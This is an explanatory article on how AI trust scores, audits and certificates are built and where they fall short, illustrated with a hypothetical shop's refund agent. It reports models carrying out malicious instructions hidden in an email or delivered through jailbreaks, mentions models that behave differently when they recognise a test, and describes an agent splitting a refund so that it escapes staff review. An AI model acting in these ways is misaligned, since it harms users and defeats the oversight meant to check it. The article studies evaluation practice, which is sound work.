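# Trust scores and third-party assessments of AI systems: how they are built, what they measure, and why one certificate is not enough

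## What trust scores, assessments and certificates are

A trust score is a single number or grade intended to summarise how trustworthy an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is. A third-party assessment is an examination of an AI system or its developer by an organisation that is neither the developer nor the customer. A certificate is a written statement that a third party issues when it concludes that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. Companies, governments and buyers use all three to make decisions about AI systems they cannot easily check themselves.

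The trade in such services is called AI assurance. The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the UK market in 2024 at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added, with third-party firms a relatively small part of it. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems also do assurance work on themselves. The terminology is not settled. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for several related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify.

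### The model and the system

Suppose an online shoe shop buys a customer-service agent from a software vendor, which rents the agent's language model from an AI laboratory. The agent reads a shopper's message, looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy, and then either refuses the refund or pays it. Refunds over £200 go to a member of staff.

That model is only one part of the product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds the line between "model" and "system" blurred almost everywhere. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In the refund agent, those components are the instructions (the shop's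 policy, the tone to take), the tools (the order database, the power to send a payment) and the safeguards, including the £200 limit. The European Commission likewise holds that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface.

The boundary between a model and the application built on it can affect who is held responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added had elicited the behaviour.

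*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) represents the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and user interface), and C is the context (who uses the system, for what task, and under whose oversight). If S and C can vary, measuring M alone is not enough to determine B. The paper gives the example of two clinical assistants with identical weights. Asked about a drug interaction, one answers at once, while the other first asks for the patient's history, medications and allergies. No test of the bare model could tell them apart. Similarly, two shoe shops could rent the same refund agent and see it treat the same complaint differently if one instructs it to keep shoppers happy and the other tells it never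 to pay before the parcel is back.

The parts also interact. In a blinded experiment with 180 transcripts, three leading models and four kinds of scaffolding, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that a prompt written to help users check an answer raised one model's score to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. A safeguard that worked well in the refund agent may therefore do nothing once the vendor switches models.

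*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing the whole system, but acknowledges that tools make the results harder to interpret. If a system can look up recent events on the internet, for example, questions about those events no longer measure its memory. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) says evaluators should separate claims about models from claims about systems, and list the tools, prompts, permissions and versions behind each result. These details are part of an assessment's scope, which is the exact system version, uses, risks and period that the assessment covers.

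### Trust, trustworthiness and compliance

Shoppers may trust the refund agent because it is quick and polite. This trust is a state of mind. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) gives the most common definition of trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions when the situation is uncertain. Trustworthiness is a fact about the agent, and depends on whether it pays the people who are owed money, refuses those who are not, and keeps shoppers' card details private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for trust between people, where trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property.

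People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Overtrust exposes them to harm they could have avoided, while undertrust makes them miss the benefits of a system that works. The researchers Lee and See used the term calibrated trust for confidence that matches what the system can and cannot do. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter definition from the literature on automation, in which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A shop manager who trusts the agent because the salesman was charming does not meet that definition, even if the agent happens to be trustworthy.

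Researchers usually check for calibration by changing how reliable a tool is and measuring whether people's reliance on it changes too. For the refund agent, staff would review proposals from one version that errs once in fifty cases and another that errs once in five, and the researcher would count how many they approved from each. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, names two mistakes people make when they rely too heavily on automation. Staff make an error of commission when they approve a bad refund because the agent proposed it, and an error of omission when they miss a fraud because the agent did not flag it.

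People disagree about what trustworthiness consists of. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the American standards agency is now revising, lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system does its job correctly and consistently. It does not endanger people, property or the environment, and it withstands attacks and recovers from faults. Somebody answers for it and discloses information about it, and people can understand how and why it reached an output. It protects privacy, and those responsible for it manage harmful bias. NIST adds that these characteristics can conflict, that choosing metrics and thresholds takes human judgment, and that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, who make the case for certification in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), want more in high-stakes settings, where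 they look for evidence that a system does good as well as evidence that it avoids harm. For the shop, that would mean asking whether shoppers get their money back faster or more fairly than they did from human staff.

Compliance is narrower than trustworthiness. A product complies when it meets the requirements of a law, standard or contract. Suppose a standard requires a written refund policy and a log of every payment. The agent complies as soon as both exist, even if the log records many bad decisions. The more demanding the standard, the closer compliance comes to trustworthiness. People who work on standards mostly speak of conformity. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary that the two main international standards bodies publish for this work, does not deal with compliance. Its central term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements.

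### What each instrument would tell the shop

Testing, in that glossary, means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. Suppose the vendor puts the refund agent through 500 scripted conversations and it makes the right decision in 485 of them, or 97 per cent. The shop now knows how often one version was right on one set of scripts. If real shoppers behaved like the scripts and the shop handled 10,000 requests a month, about 300 decisions a month would be wrong. These might be refusals that make honest shoppers ask twice, or payments to one fraudster who has found a phrase that works, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between them. The test also doesn't cover situations the scriptwriters did not think of, or the shop's own instructions if the vendor used default ones.

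Next, a rating firm gives the agent a trust score of 82 out of 100. The firm uses an aggregation rule, such as a weighted average, to combine several measured inputs, called indicators. These are the 97 per cent, the answers to a security questionnaire, the presence of a privacy policy and the number of past incidents. The shop can now rank the agent above a rival that scored 74, which would be hard to do from two folders of test results. But it cannot tell from the score alone why the agent didn't get more than 82. An agent with excellent refund decisions and incomplete paperwork could get the same score as one with mediocre decisions and perfect paperwork, and the difference would matter a great deal to the shop.

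An audit starts from criteria fixed in advance. The auditor gathers information, judges objectively how far the thing under audit meets them, and reports a conclusion. One criterion for the refund agent might be that every refund above £200 is referred to a member of staff. The auditor reads the logs from January to March, samples 200 orders with refunds, and finds two in which the agent paid back £300 as two refunds of £150, so nobody on the staff saw them. A trust score would have revealed this only if somebody had first looked for it. The auditor would record the exceptions and conclude that the control mostly worked. A careful auditor would also state an assurance level, which is the degree of confidence that the auditor's access and evidence can support. The report would not cover whether £200 was a sensible limit, because nobody made that a criterion, or what the agent did in April,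 because the logs stopped in March.

Auditors and similar bodies also check claims. In ISO/IEC terms, verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, for instance that wrong refunds fell by half at the vendor's last client. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, for instance that wrong refunds will fall by half at the shoe shop.

The last form of evidence is a certificate, in which a certification body that has examined the vendor states that the vendor's procedures for managing AI meet a named standard. The shop learns that an outsider has looked at how the company assigns responsibility, records risks and handles complaints, but it learns little about the refund agent. Certificates for products also exist, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), from a working group convened at the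 University of Toronto, warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. Even a product certificate would cover only the version and uses within its scope, and ISO/IEC add that the assurance it conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

If the vendor issues the same statement about itself, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial at a particular kind of work. It comes from an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service or the Standards Council of Canada. An accredited certifier is a better sign than an unaccredited one, but the accreditation body has not examined the refund agent.

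### First, second and third parties

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an assessment is first-party if it is done by the vendor's own test team or by an outside consultant whom the vendor hires and controls. It is second-party if a shop tests an AI agent before buying it, or sends someone to do so on its behalf, because the shop has a user's interest in the product. It is third-party if the assessor is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC warn readers not to confuse these labels with the parties to a contract.

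Writers on AI often make that connection. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) stays close to the older convention, in which third-party auditors are ostensibly independent organisations hired to do the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts anyone under contract to the developer as second-party, including the big accounting firms, and keeps "third-party" for those with no contract, such as journalists, researchers and affected communities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired auditor "external" and the unhired one "third-party". An accounting firm that the vendor pays to audit the refund agent could therefore be a third party, a second party or an external auditor, depending on the paper. Sources also classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC give regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as an example of a second party, since they represent users,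 while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists regulatory agencies among third parties. The broad sense of "third party", neither developer nor customer, includes the accounting firm, the regulator and the journalist, so a reader still has to find out who paid for the assessment.

### Who relies on them

The shop must decide whether to buy the agent and how much money to let it handle. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) says such a buyer needs "decision-ready evidence", meaning indicators drawn from observing AI in use that help people outside the technical team judge usefulness and risk in their own setting. Buyers can also change what sellers do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that SOC 2, a voluntary audit standard for data security, became effectively compulsory once large corporate customers began to demand it from suppliers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute would like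 governments to put the same pressure on sellers by making AI certification part of public procurement.

An insurer has to decide whether to cover the shop's losses from wrong refunds, and at what premium. Munich Re covers certain risks of AI underperformance with the support of a separate validation service, and Armilla AI sells verification together with a reinsurer-backed warranty on measures such as accuracy and fairness. Regulators use assessments to decide whether a company has met its legal duties. A company's board may commission an audit to check whether the controls management describes are in place, and may delay a launch until it has the results.

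Investors would like to use such evidence but mostly feel unable to judge it. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small and covers only one kind of investor. A 2025 Pew survey cited in the same paper found that 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A shopper will never read the audit report on the refund agent, and at most sees a mark on the shop's website before deciding whether to type in a card number.

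### One date, repeated checks, and action without review

The vendor's test took place on one day, and the auditor's logs ended in March. Both assessments are point-in-time, meaning their evidence comes from a single date or a short period. Readers cannot always tell when an assessment took place. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a review of 4,766 academic papers that evaluate language models, of which only 18.4 per cent stated the date of the evaluation.

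Continuous monitoring is repeated, largely automatic observation of a deployed system, tied to rules for acting on the findings. For the refund agent, a program might count the refunds paid each hour and the orders with more than one refund, and suspend payments if the hourly total passes £5,000. NIST observes that organisations often use ongoing testing or monitoring to establish that a deployed system is valid and reliable. Monitoring aims to catch drift, a change in the system's behaviour or conditions of use after the assessment, such as a new kind of fraud spreading among shoppers. Some changes are known in advance to be retest triggers, events that end the validity of the old result until someone checks again. An update by the laboratory to the model inside the agent is one example. Certification has a slower counterpart to monitoring, which ISO/IEC call surveillance. The certifier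 repeats its assessment activities at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the requirements are no longer met.

How much these checks matter depends on what can stop the agent's decision before it takes effect. Unsupervised deployment is use in which a system's actions take effect without a person reviewing them first or being able to stop them. The refund agent is supervised for payments above £200, because a member of staff approves each one, but not for payments below £200, which are made at once. If the shop held these smaller refunds for half an hour while someone watched the queue and could cancel them, they would be supervised too. A monthly look at the totals would not make them supervised, since the money would already be gone. The two £300 refunds in the auditor's sample were also unsupervised, although the shop had good reason to think that a person was approving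 payments of that size.

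## How a trust score is calculated

The rating firm that gave the refund agent 82 out of 100 first chose which dimensions of trustworthiness to count, such as security or reliability. It then chose indicators for each dimension, collected evidence, converted the results to a common scale, weighted them, and combined them with an aggregation rule. Many firms then turn the total into a letter grade. A different choice at any of these steps can change the score even if the agent stays the same.

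Statisticians faced the same problems long before AI when they built composite indicators, such as indices that rank countries by technology, competitiveness or sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares building one to building a mathematical model. Both depend more on craft than on agreed scientific rules, and the result is justified if it suits its purpose and other experts accept it.

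AgentAudit is an open-source tool for scoring AI agents, developed under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) gives the tool's formula, its weights and the total for every test run, so a reader can follow most of the calculation.

### Dimensions, indicators and evidence

AgentAudit's dimensions follow the stages of an agent's work, from receiving an instruction to reporting the result. Each of the ten components gets a score from 0 to 100.

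| Component | What it checks | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Whether the instruction that reached the model still matches what the user wanted | 0.15 |
| Tool correctness | Whether the tools returned the right answer | 0.15 |
| Planner | Whether the plan was logical and efficient | 0.10 |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent called the right tools | 0.10 |
| Tool invocation | Whether it gave those tools the right inputs | 0.10 |
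| Alignment | Whether its reasoning about a harmful request was sound | 0.10 |
| Memory | Whether it recalled the right stored facts | 0.08 |
| Tool faithfulness | Whether its answer matched what the tools returned | 0.08 |
| Security | Whether it resisted six kinds of attack | 0.08 |
| Execution integrity | Whether it worked in the expected way, without detours | 0.06 |

For the refund agent, tool correctness would fall if the order database returned the wrong price for a pair of boots. If the database correctly returned £40 and the agent told the shopper £400, tool faithfulness would fall instead.

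AgentAudit runs the agent in a simulated setting, such as a bank or an email inbox, and stores the right answers where the model cannot access them. It records the instructions, the plan, each tool call, and the final answer, then scores the record after the run ends. It compares numbers and categories with the stored answers. It uses another language model with a written rubric to judge things like the quality of a plan, and that model's biases can affect the score.

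Other schemes collect different evidence. RiskRubric, a rating from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, began with six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reports that each model received more than 1,000 prompts testing reliability and more than 200 adversarial prompts, and that the raters also checked published documents such as licence terms.

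Collibra, which sells software for data and AI governance, bases its *AI trust score* mostly on a customer's internal records. The score reflects, for example, whether the AI system has a named owner, a written description and a completed risk assessment. HCS-25, a draft method from the standards group Hashgraph Online (HOL), uses reputation data from external sources. HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* lists inputs including uptime, marketplace feedback, benchmark results and the popularity of a project's code. Both pages were published by the organisations that run the schemes, so they are useful for understanding the calculations but are not evidence that the scores are reliable.

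The refund agent could therefore receive four "trust scores" that share almost no inputs. A high score from Collibra and a low one from AgentAudit would not contradict each other, because Collibra would be rating the shop's records and AgentAudit the agent's behavior in a simulation. This comparison does not establish how well either score measures trustworthiness.

### Converting results to a common scale

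The rating firm can't add a 97 per cent pass rate to two past incidents and a privacy policy. It first has to normalise them, which means converting them to the same scale. One common method, min-max normalisation, gives the worst system in a group 0 and the best 100:

normalised score = 100 × (result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

Suppose the refund agent passes 97 per cent of its tests and its three rivals pass 95, 96 and 98 per cent. Its normalised score is 100 × (97 − 95) ÷ (98 − 95), or 67. If a fifth agent with a pass rate of 60 per cent joins the comparison, the refund agent's score rises to 97, although its performance hasn't changed. The OECD handbook warns that extreme values can distort this method. Ranking the systems avoids that problem but doesn't show how far apart they are. Scoring against a fixed target, say 99 per cent, keeps the score independent of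 the other systems, but somebody has to choose the target.

A trust score needs a conversion table to turn yes-or-no facts and categories into points. Collibra makes three checks on documentation and awards 100 points for passing all three, 60 for two, 40 for one and 0 for none. It also scores the risk of a particular use of AI, awarding 100 points for low risk, 50 for medium, 10 for high and 0 if nobody has rated it. Collibra awards the 10 points for high risk because somebody completed the assessment. This factor therefore reflects both how risky the use is and whether the customer has assessed it.

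If an agent's uptime has not been measured directly, HOL's *HCS-25 (Appendix)* suggests a score that falls linearly from 100 to 0 over the 24 hours after the agent was last online, so an agent that has been offline for six hours scores 75. For the volume of user feedback, it suggests a logarithmic score with a ceiling. Below the ceiling, going from 9 reviews to 99 adds as much as going from 99 to 999. This limits what a vendor can gain by flooding a marketplace with reviews.

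A trust score also needs a rule for missing results. In HCS-25, an agent that is expected to hold a conversation but has no result on a simple maths test gets 0 for it. If a model does not appear on a leaderboard, that leaderboard is left out of its average. Leaving out missing results can create an incentive to collect less data. Collibra scores a version of an agent on documentation, progress through its lifecycle, the governance of its data, and the share of monitoring checks it passed in the last seven days. If there is no monitoring data, the last factor is dropped. Suppose all four factors have equal weight, the first three average 90, and the agent passes 60 per cent of its monitoring checks. Its score is 82.5, but would rise to 90 if the customer switched monitoring off.

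Old results pose a similar problem, so HCS-25 multiplies stale data by a discount and publishes each score with a timestamp. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a formula for "skills", the third-party add-ons that let an agent do new things. A skill's score t days after its last update is its original score multiplied by e^(−0.01t), which halves it about every 69 days. The decay is a proxy for risks that tend to build up in neglected software, such as unpatched flaws, but the score falls just as fast for a skill that is finished and needed no update.

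### Weights

Most of these schemes combine their scores with a weighted average. If a system has n component scores s₁ to sₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the total is:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Two rating firms could agree on every measurement and still recommend different systems because they weight the measurements differently. For example, the shoe shop might be choosing between agent A, which scores 90 on capability and 60 on security, and agent B, which scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 77.5 to 75. If capability counts for 0.6 and security for 0.4, A scores higher, by 78 to 76. In general, if capability has weight w and security has weight 1 − w, A's total is 60 + 30w and B's is 85 − 15w, so A scores higher whenever w is above 25/45, or about 0.56.

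Nag and colleagues give instruction integrity and tool correctness the most weight in AgentAudit because a failure in either spoils every later stage. They give execution integrity the least because an unnecessary detour lowers quality but doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. These reasons support a ranking, but they don't explain why security should count for 0.08 rather than 0.20. Nag and colleagues call the weights configurable defaults that "remain to be calibrated empirically".

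According to the OECD handbook, the weights in a weighted average are exchange rates between its components, though readers naturally take them as measures of importance. AgentAudit's weights of 0.08 for security and 0.15 for instruction integrity mean that a gain of 8 points in instruction integrity offsets a loss of 15 points in security. The formula is unsuitable for anyone who would refuse that trade, even if they agree that instruction integrity matters more.

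The handbook notes that equal weights are still a judgement, and that they can disguise the lack of any evidence for choosing others. With equal weights, if two indicators measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts twice. A dimension with many indicators also outweighs a dimension with few.

HCS-25's published example lists five components: uptime at 99.7, marketplace credibility at 73.1, two measures of verified output at 92.3 and 85, and simple maths at 86. The total of 87.4 is their weighted average if maths has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others has a weight of 1. Output verification has a listed weight of 1, the same as uptime, but it counts for twice as much because it yields two components.

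The largest weight in HCS-25's default list is 6, for a model's win rate in head-to-head comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Most of the other weights are 1 or less. A language model might be scored on that win rate, its popularity on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (0.8), its place on a leaderboard (1) and its results from another benchmark service (0.5). If each source yields one component, the win rate makes up 72 per cent of the model's trust score. Anyone can look up the weights and recompute the score, which is an advantage over a secret formula, but a buyer who sees only the total is unlikely to guess how much of it comes from the win rate.

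RiskRubric changed its weights in 2026. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced that a second version would replace the reputation pillar, which had mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. The new pillar, excessive agency, covers whether a system stays within its scope and boundaries.

| Pillar | Example model's score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 95 | 25% | 20% |
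| Reliability | 90 | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 85 | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 60 | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 70 | 15% | 16% |
| Excessive agency | 50 | – | 16% |
| Reputation | 90 | 5% | – |

A model with the scores in the second column would total 82.8 under the old weights and 75.8 under the new ones. The lower figure may well be the better guide for a buyer of agents, since an agent that exceeds its authority can do damage. But somebody comparing the two figures without knowing that the weights had changed would think the model had become less trustworthy. The new version will also adjust its scoring to the type of service, so it will not use the same weights for models, agents and the servers that give agents access to tools.

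### Aggregation rules

A weighted average is compensatory, meaning that a high score in one place makes up for a low score in another. Suppose an agent scores 95 on nine of AgentAudit's components and 10 on security. The nine good components have a combined weight of 0.92, so the weighted average is:

(0.92 × 95) + (0.08 × 10) = 87.4 + 0.8 = 88.2

An agent that nearly every attacker can take over would get a score that most people would read as good. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the components instead of adding them, with each raised to the power of its weight:

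G = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

For the same agent, the weighted geometric mean is 95^0.92 × 10^0.08, or about 79. A third rule uses the lowest component score, and a fourth caps the weighted average if a critical component scores too low.

| Rule | Total with nine components at 95 and security at 10 |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 88.2 |
| Weighted geometric mean | about 79 |
| Weighted average with AgentAudit's cap | 30 |
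| Minimum | 10 |

The geometric mean still lets high scores compensate for low ones, but a low score takes larger gains elsewhere to offset, so a vendor gains more from fixing a weakness. Under the weighted average, raising security from 10 to 20 adds 0.8 points to the total and raising instruction integrity from 95 to 100 adds 0.75, so the vendor may as well do whichever is cheaper. Under the geometric mean, the security improvement adds about 4.5 points and the instruction integrity improvement about 0.6. The OECD handbook likewise says that countries have more reason to work on their weakest areas if an index is geometric. It adds that neither method is suitable if a gain in one dimension must never offset a loss in another.

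Using the lowest score as the total prevents high scores from offsetting a low one, but it ignores every other result. An agent with 10 on security and 95 elsewhere gets the same total as one with 10 on everything. A single measurement that is wrongly low, even among ten, is also enough to give a good system a low total.

AgentAudit caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below. Nag and colleagues added this rule because an average can hide one severe failure among nine good scores. The cap prevents the 88.2 in the example, but it also makes the total change sharply at the threshold. If the other nine components score 95, a security score of 30 gives a total of 89.8, while a security score of 29.9 gives a total of 30. That 0.1-point difference, which may be within measurement error, lowers the total by almost 60 points.

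The choice of critical components is also hard to reconcile with the weights. Instruction integrity has the joint highest weight but can't trigger the cap, whereas execution integrity can, despite having the lowest weight because detours affect only quality. An agent that scored 0 on instruction integrity and 95 on everything else would get 80.8. In practice, an attack that replaced the user's instruction might also lower the security score and trigger the cap that way, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

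Averaging within a component can also keep failures from triggering the cap. AgentAudit's security score is a weighted average over six kinds of attack. Jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules, count for 20 per cent of it. Suppose an agent is tested on all six, fails every jailbreak test and scores 95 on the other five kinds. Its security score is 76, well above the threshold, and with 95 on the other nine components its total is 93.5. Starting from these scores, the agent would have to score 0 on at least four of the six kinds of attack to trigger the cap.

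Bhardwaj combines averaging with a weakest-link rule. Each skill, or add-on, gets its own score between 0 and 1, which the formula multiplies by the lowest score among all the software it depends on. A skill with a score of 0.9 whose lowest-scoring dependency has 0.5 ends up with 0.45, lower than either. This makes sense for add-ons because one malicious dependency can compromise everything built on it.

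### What AgentAudit found for five models

Nag and colleagues ran five models through nine tasks, once each, and averaged the nine totals. Some tasks contained an attack, such as an email with hidden instructions, and others only tested ordinary competence.

| Model | Mean | Highest task | Lowest task | Tasks at exactly 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 98 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 99 | 30 | 2 |
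| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | 99 | 19 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 81 | 13 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | 47 | 13 | 0 |

GPT-5 hit the cap on the email task and on a jailbreak. On the other seven tasks it averaged 95.0, against 95.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. Almost all of the gap between the two models therefore comes from two runs. Each was a single trial, so either result could have been bad luck. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored every run, including its own.

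Averaging across tasks partly undoes the cap. A critical failure limits a task's total to 30, but seven good results raise the mean to 80.6, and a buyer who sees only that figure won't know that the model failed critically on two of the nine tasks. Reporting the lowest task score next to the mean would immediately reveal that a critical failure occurred.

AgentAudit also assigns each run to a behavioural class, which reveals differences that don't show up in the totals. Sarvam 105B was classed as "unsafe compliance" on four tasks, meaning it understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. Llama 3.3 70B did so on two tasks, and on five others it avoided harm only because it failed to understand the task. A shop could limit the damage from poor comprehension by giving the agent simpler work, but better comprehension would not fix unsafe compliance.

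The class and the score sometimes conflict. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on the email task, but AgentAudit classed the run as unsafe compliance. It also gave that label to both leading models on the trip-planning task, where they scored 90 and 91, although that task was a control with no attack. Either the classifier made a mistake there or the label covers more cases than its definition does. A company that approved agents by score would accept runs that it would reject if it went by class.

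### Grades and confidence

RiskRubric converts its total into a grade from A to F. A grade is easier for a busy manager to use than a number, but it loses information. If B started at 80 and C at 70, a model with 79.9 would look worse than one with 80.1 and no better than one with 71.

The names of grades can mislead too. Bhardwaj calls any skill with a score of 0.75 or more "formally verified". The score is a weighted sum of the author's identity (0.3), an automated analysis of what the skill does (0.3), its standing among users (0.2) and its past record (0.2). A skill with no dependencies that gets 0.2 on the analysis and perfect marks on everything else reaches 0.76 and earns the top label. If the analysis finds a critical violation and gives it 0, the skill still reaches 0.70 and counts as "community verified". Requiring a skill to pass the analysis before it can be called verified would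 solve this problem. A skill that starts at 0.80 can also lose the top label within a week if nobody updates it, although nothing about its verification has changed.

A grade also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Catteddu announced that RiskRubric's second version would include a confidence index, based on how many separate testing tools, or "scanners", contributed to the score. Version 1 had one scanner, while the new version starts with scanners from Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each scanner's operator must keep its raw results for audit and disclose when it is scoring its own products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes a common method for all the scanners, with scores based on an attack's impact, likelihood and success rate.

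More scanners should catch more kinds of failure, but the number of scanners doesn't measure how well they agree. If confidence is based on that number, a model that three scanners score at 50, 80 and 95 gets a higher confidence value than it would from a single scanner, even though the spread is a reason for doubt. AgentAudit instead estimates confidence from how closely its different checks agree. It reports a confidence value for each of its ten components and doesn't combine them into one.

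### Several scores in place of one

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single score. "Aggregators" think such a score can capture something real and will get policymakers' attention. "Non-aggregators" would publish only a good set of indicators, because they consider any weighting arbitrary.

The main attempt at a standard for AI trust scores leans towards the second camp. It is P8000.1, which is being developed by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards. The method gives separate scores for seven areas: accountability, human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. The working group approved a first draft in April 2026. The IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess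 the Trustworthiness* page still lists it as an active project, so it is not yet a published standard.

The project grew out of a joint specification by four organisations. The IEEE Standards Association (2024) presented this specification as a graded alternative to pass-or-fail assessment and as the basis for a European "AI Trust" label. One of its sources was a German specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), which divides each value, such as transparency, into criteria, and each criterion into questions with answers graded from A to G. One question is whether the origin of the training data is documented, with grades ranging from A for detailed, structured datasheets to G for no documentation. If a product's sub-systems get different grades on a question, the lowest grade counts.

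With separate scores, the shoe shop could insist on high marks for privacy and accept less on environmental well-being, while a hospital could do the reverse. Neither would depend on weights chosen by someone else. However, somebody still has to combine the answers to many questions into each score. The buyer also has to reach a single decision, so if the shop compares five agents on seven scores, it will have to weigh the scores itself, perhaps less carefully than a rating firm would. A practical compromise is to publish the total together with every component, as AgentAudit and HCS-25 do.

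### Sensitivity analysis

Many of these choices are open to dispute, so a careful rater will check how much they affect the scores. The OECD handbook recommends uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the final scores change when the doubtful inputs vary, and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of that change each input causes. The rater can add or remove indicators, allow for errors in the data, fill in missing data differently, and try other scales, weights and aggregation rules. The result is a range of plausible ranks for each system instead of a single rank.

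The handbook uses a simple simulation with random weights to test how closely an index tracks another variable. The analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, divides each number by their sum so that the weights add up to 1, recalculates all the scores, and repeats this 10,000 times. For systems A and B, this simulation would put A ahead in about 40 per cent of the draws and B ahead in about 60 per cent. If the shop considers only capability weights between 0.4 and 0.6 reasonable, and all of them equally likely, A leads in about 22 per cent of cases.

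The aggregation rule matters less in this example. With a geometric mean, A needs a capability weight above about 0.58 to win, instead of 0.56. If the score is the minimum, B wins by 70 to 60 whatever the weights. The shop can conclude that B is the better choice unless it cares much more about capability than about security. That conclusion is more useful than knowing that one agent scored 77.5 and the other 75.

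Nag and colleagues report no analysis of this kind. Their paper gives the total for each run but not the ten scores behind it, so readers who want to try other weights would have to run the published code themselves. RiskRubric requires its scanners to produce stable scores when they retest a system, which guards against measurement noise but doesn't test the weights. HOL stresses that the same inputs and settings always produce the same HCS-25 score, which makes a score easy to check but doesn't show that the weights are well chosen.

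A ranking can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, so the OECD handbook also recommends comparing a composite score with something it should be related to. Its example is an index of countries' technological achievement, which accounts for about 47 per cent of the variation in income per head among OECD members. For refund agents, the equivalent would be to check whether those with higher trust scores pay fewer wrong refunds.

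## What trust scores measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property in its name. One test of a trust score's construct validity is whether agents with higher scores pay fewer wrong refunds. A score that mostly reflects how much paperwork the vendor has produced has little construct validity. Validity depends heavily on the indicators that go into a score, which are of four kinds: documents and policies, behaviour in tests, reputation, and outcomes in use.

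### Four kinds of indicator

A document shows that a company has made a commitment or described a practice, and outsiders can later hold the company to it. People can also score documents fairly consistently. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), two team members independently scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the results. But a written refund policy doesn't show that the refund agent follows it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that all attempts to score AI companies are limited by a lack of information about what happens inside the companies. Companies can also rewrite their documents. According to the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped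 earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

Tests show what a system did under known conditions. Other people can repeat them, and they can reveal a failure before it harms a shopper. Many tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Benchmarks are often much simpler than real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68 per cent relied on isolated exchanges of one message and one reply. Such tests could miss a fraudster who needs ten messages to talk the refund agent into a payment. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

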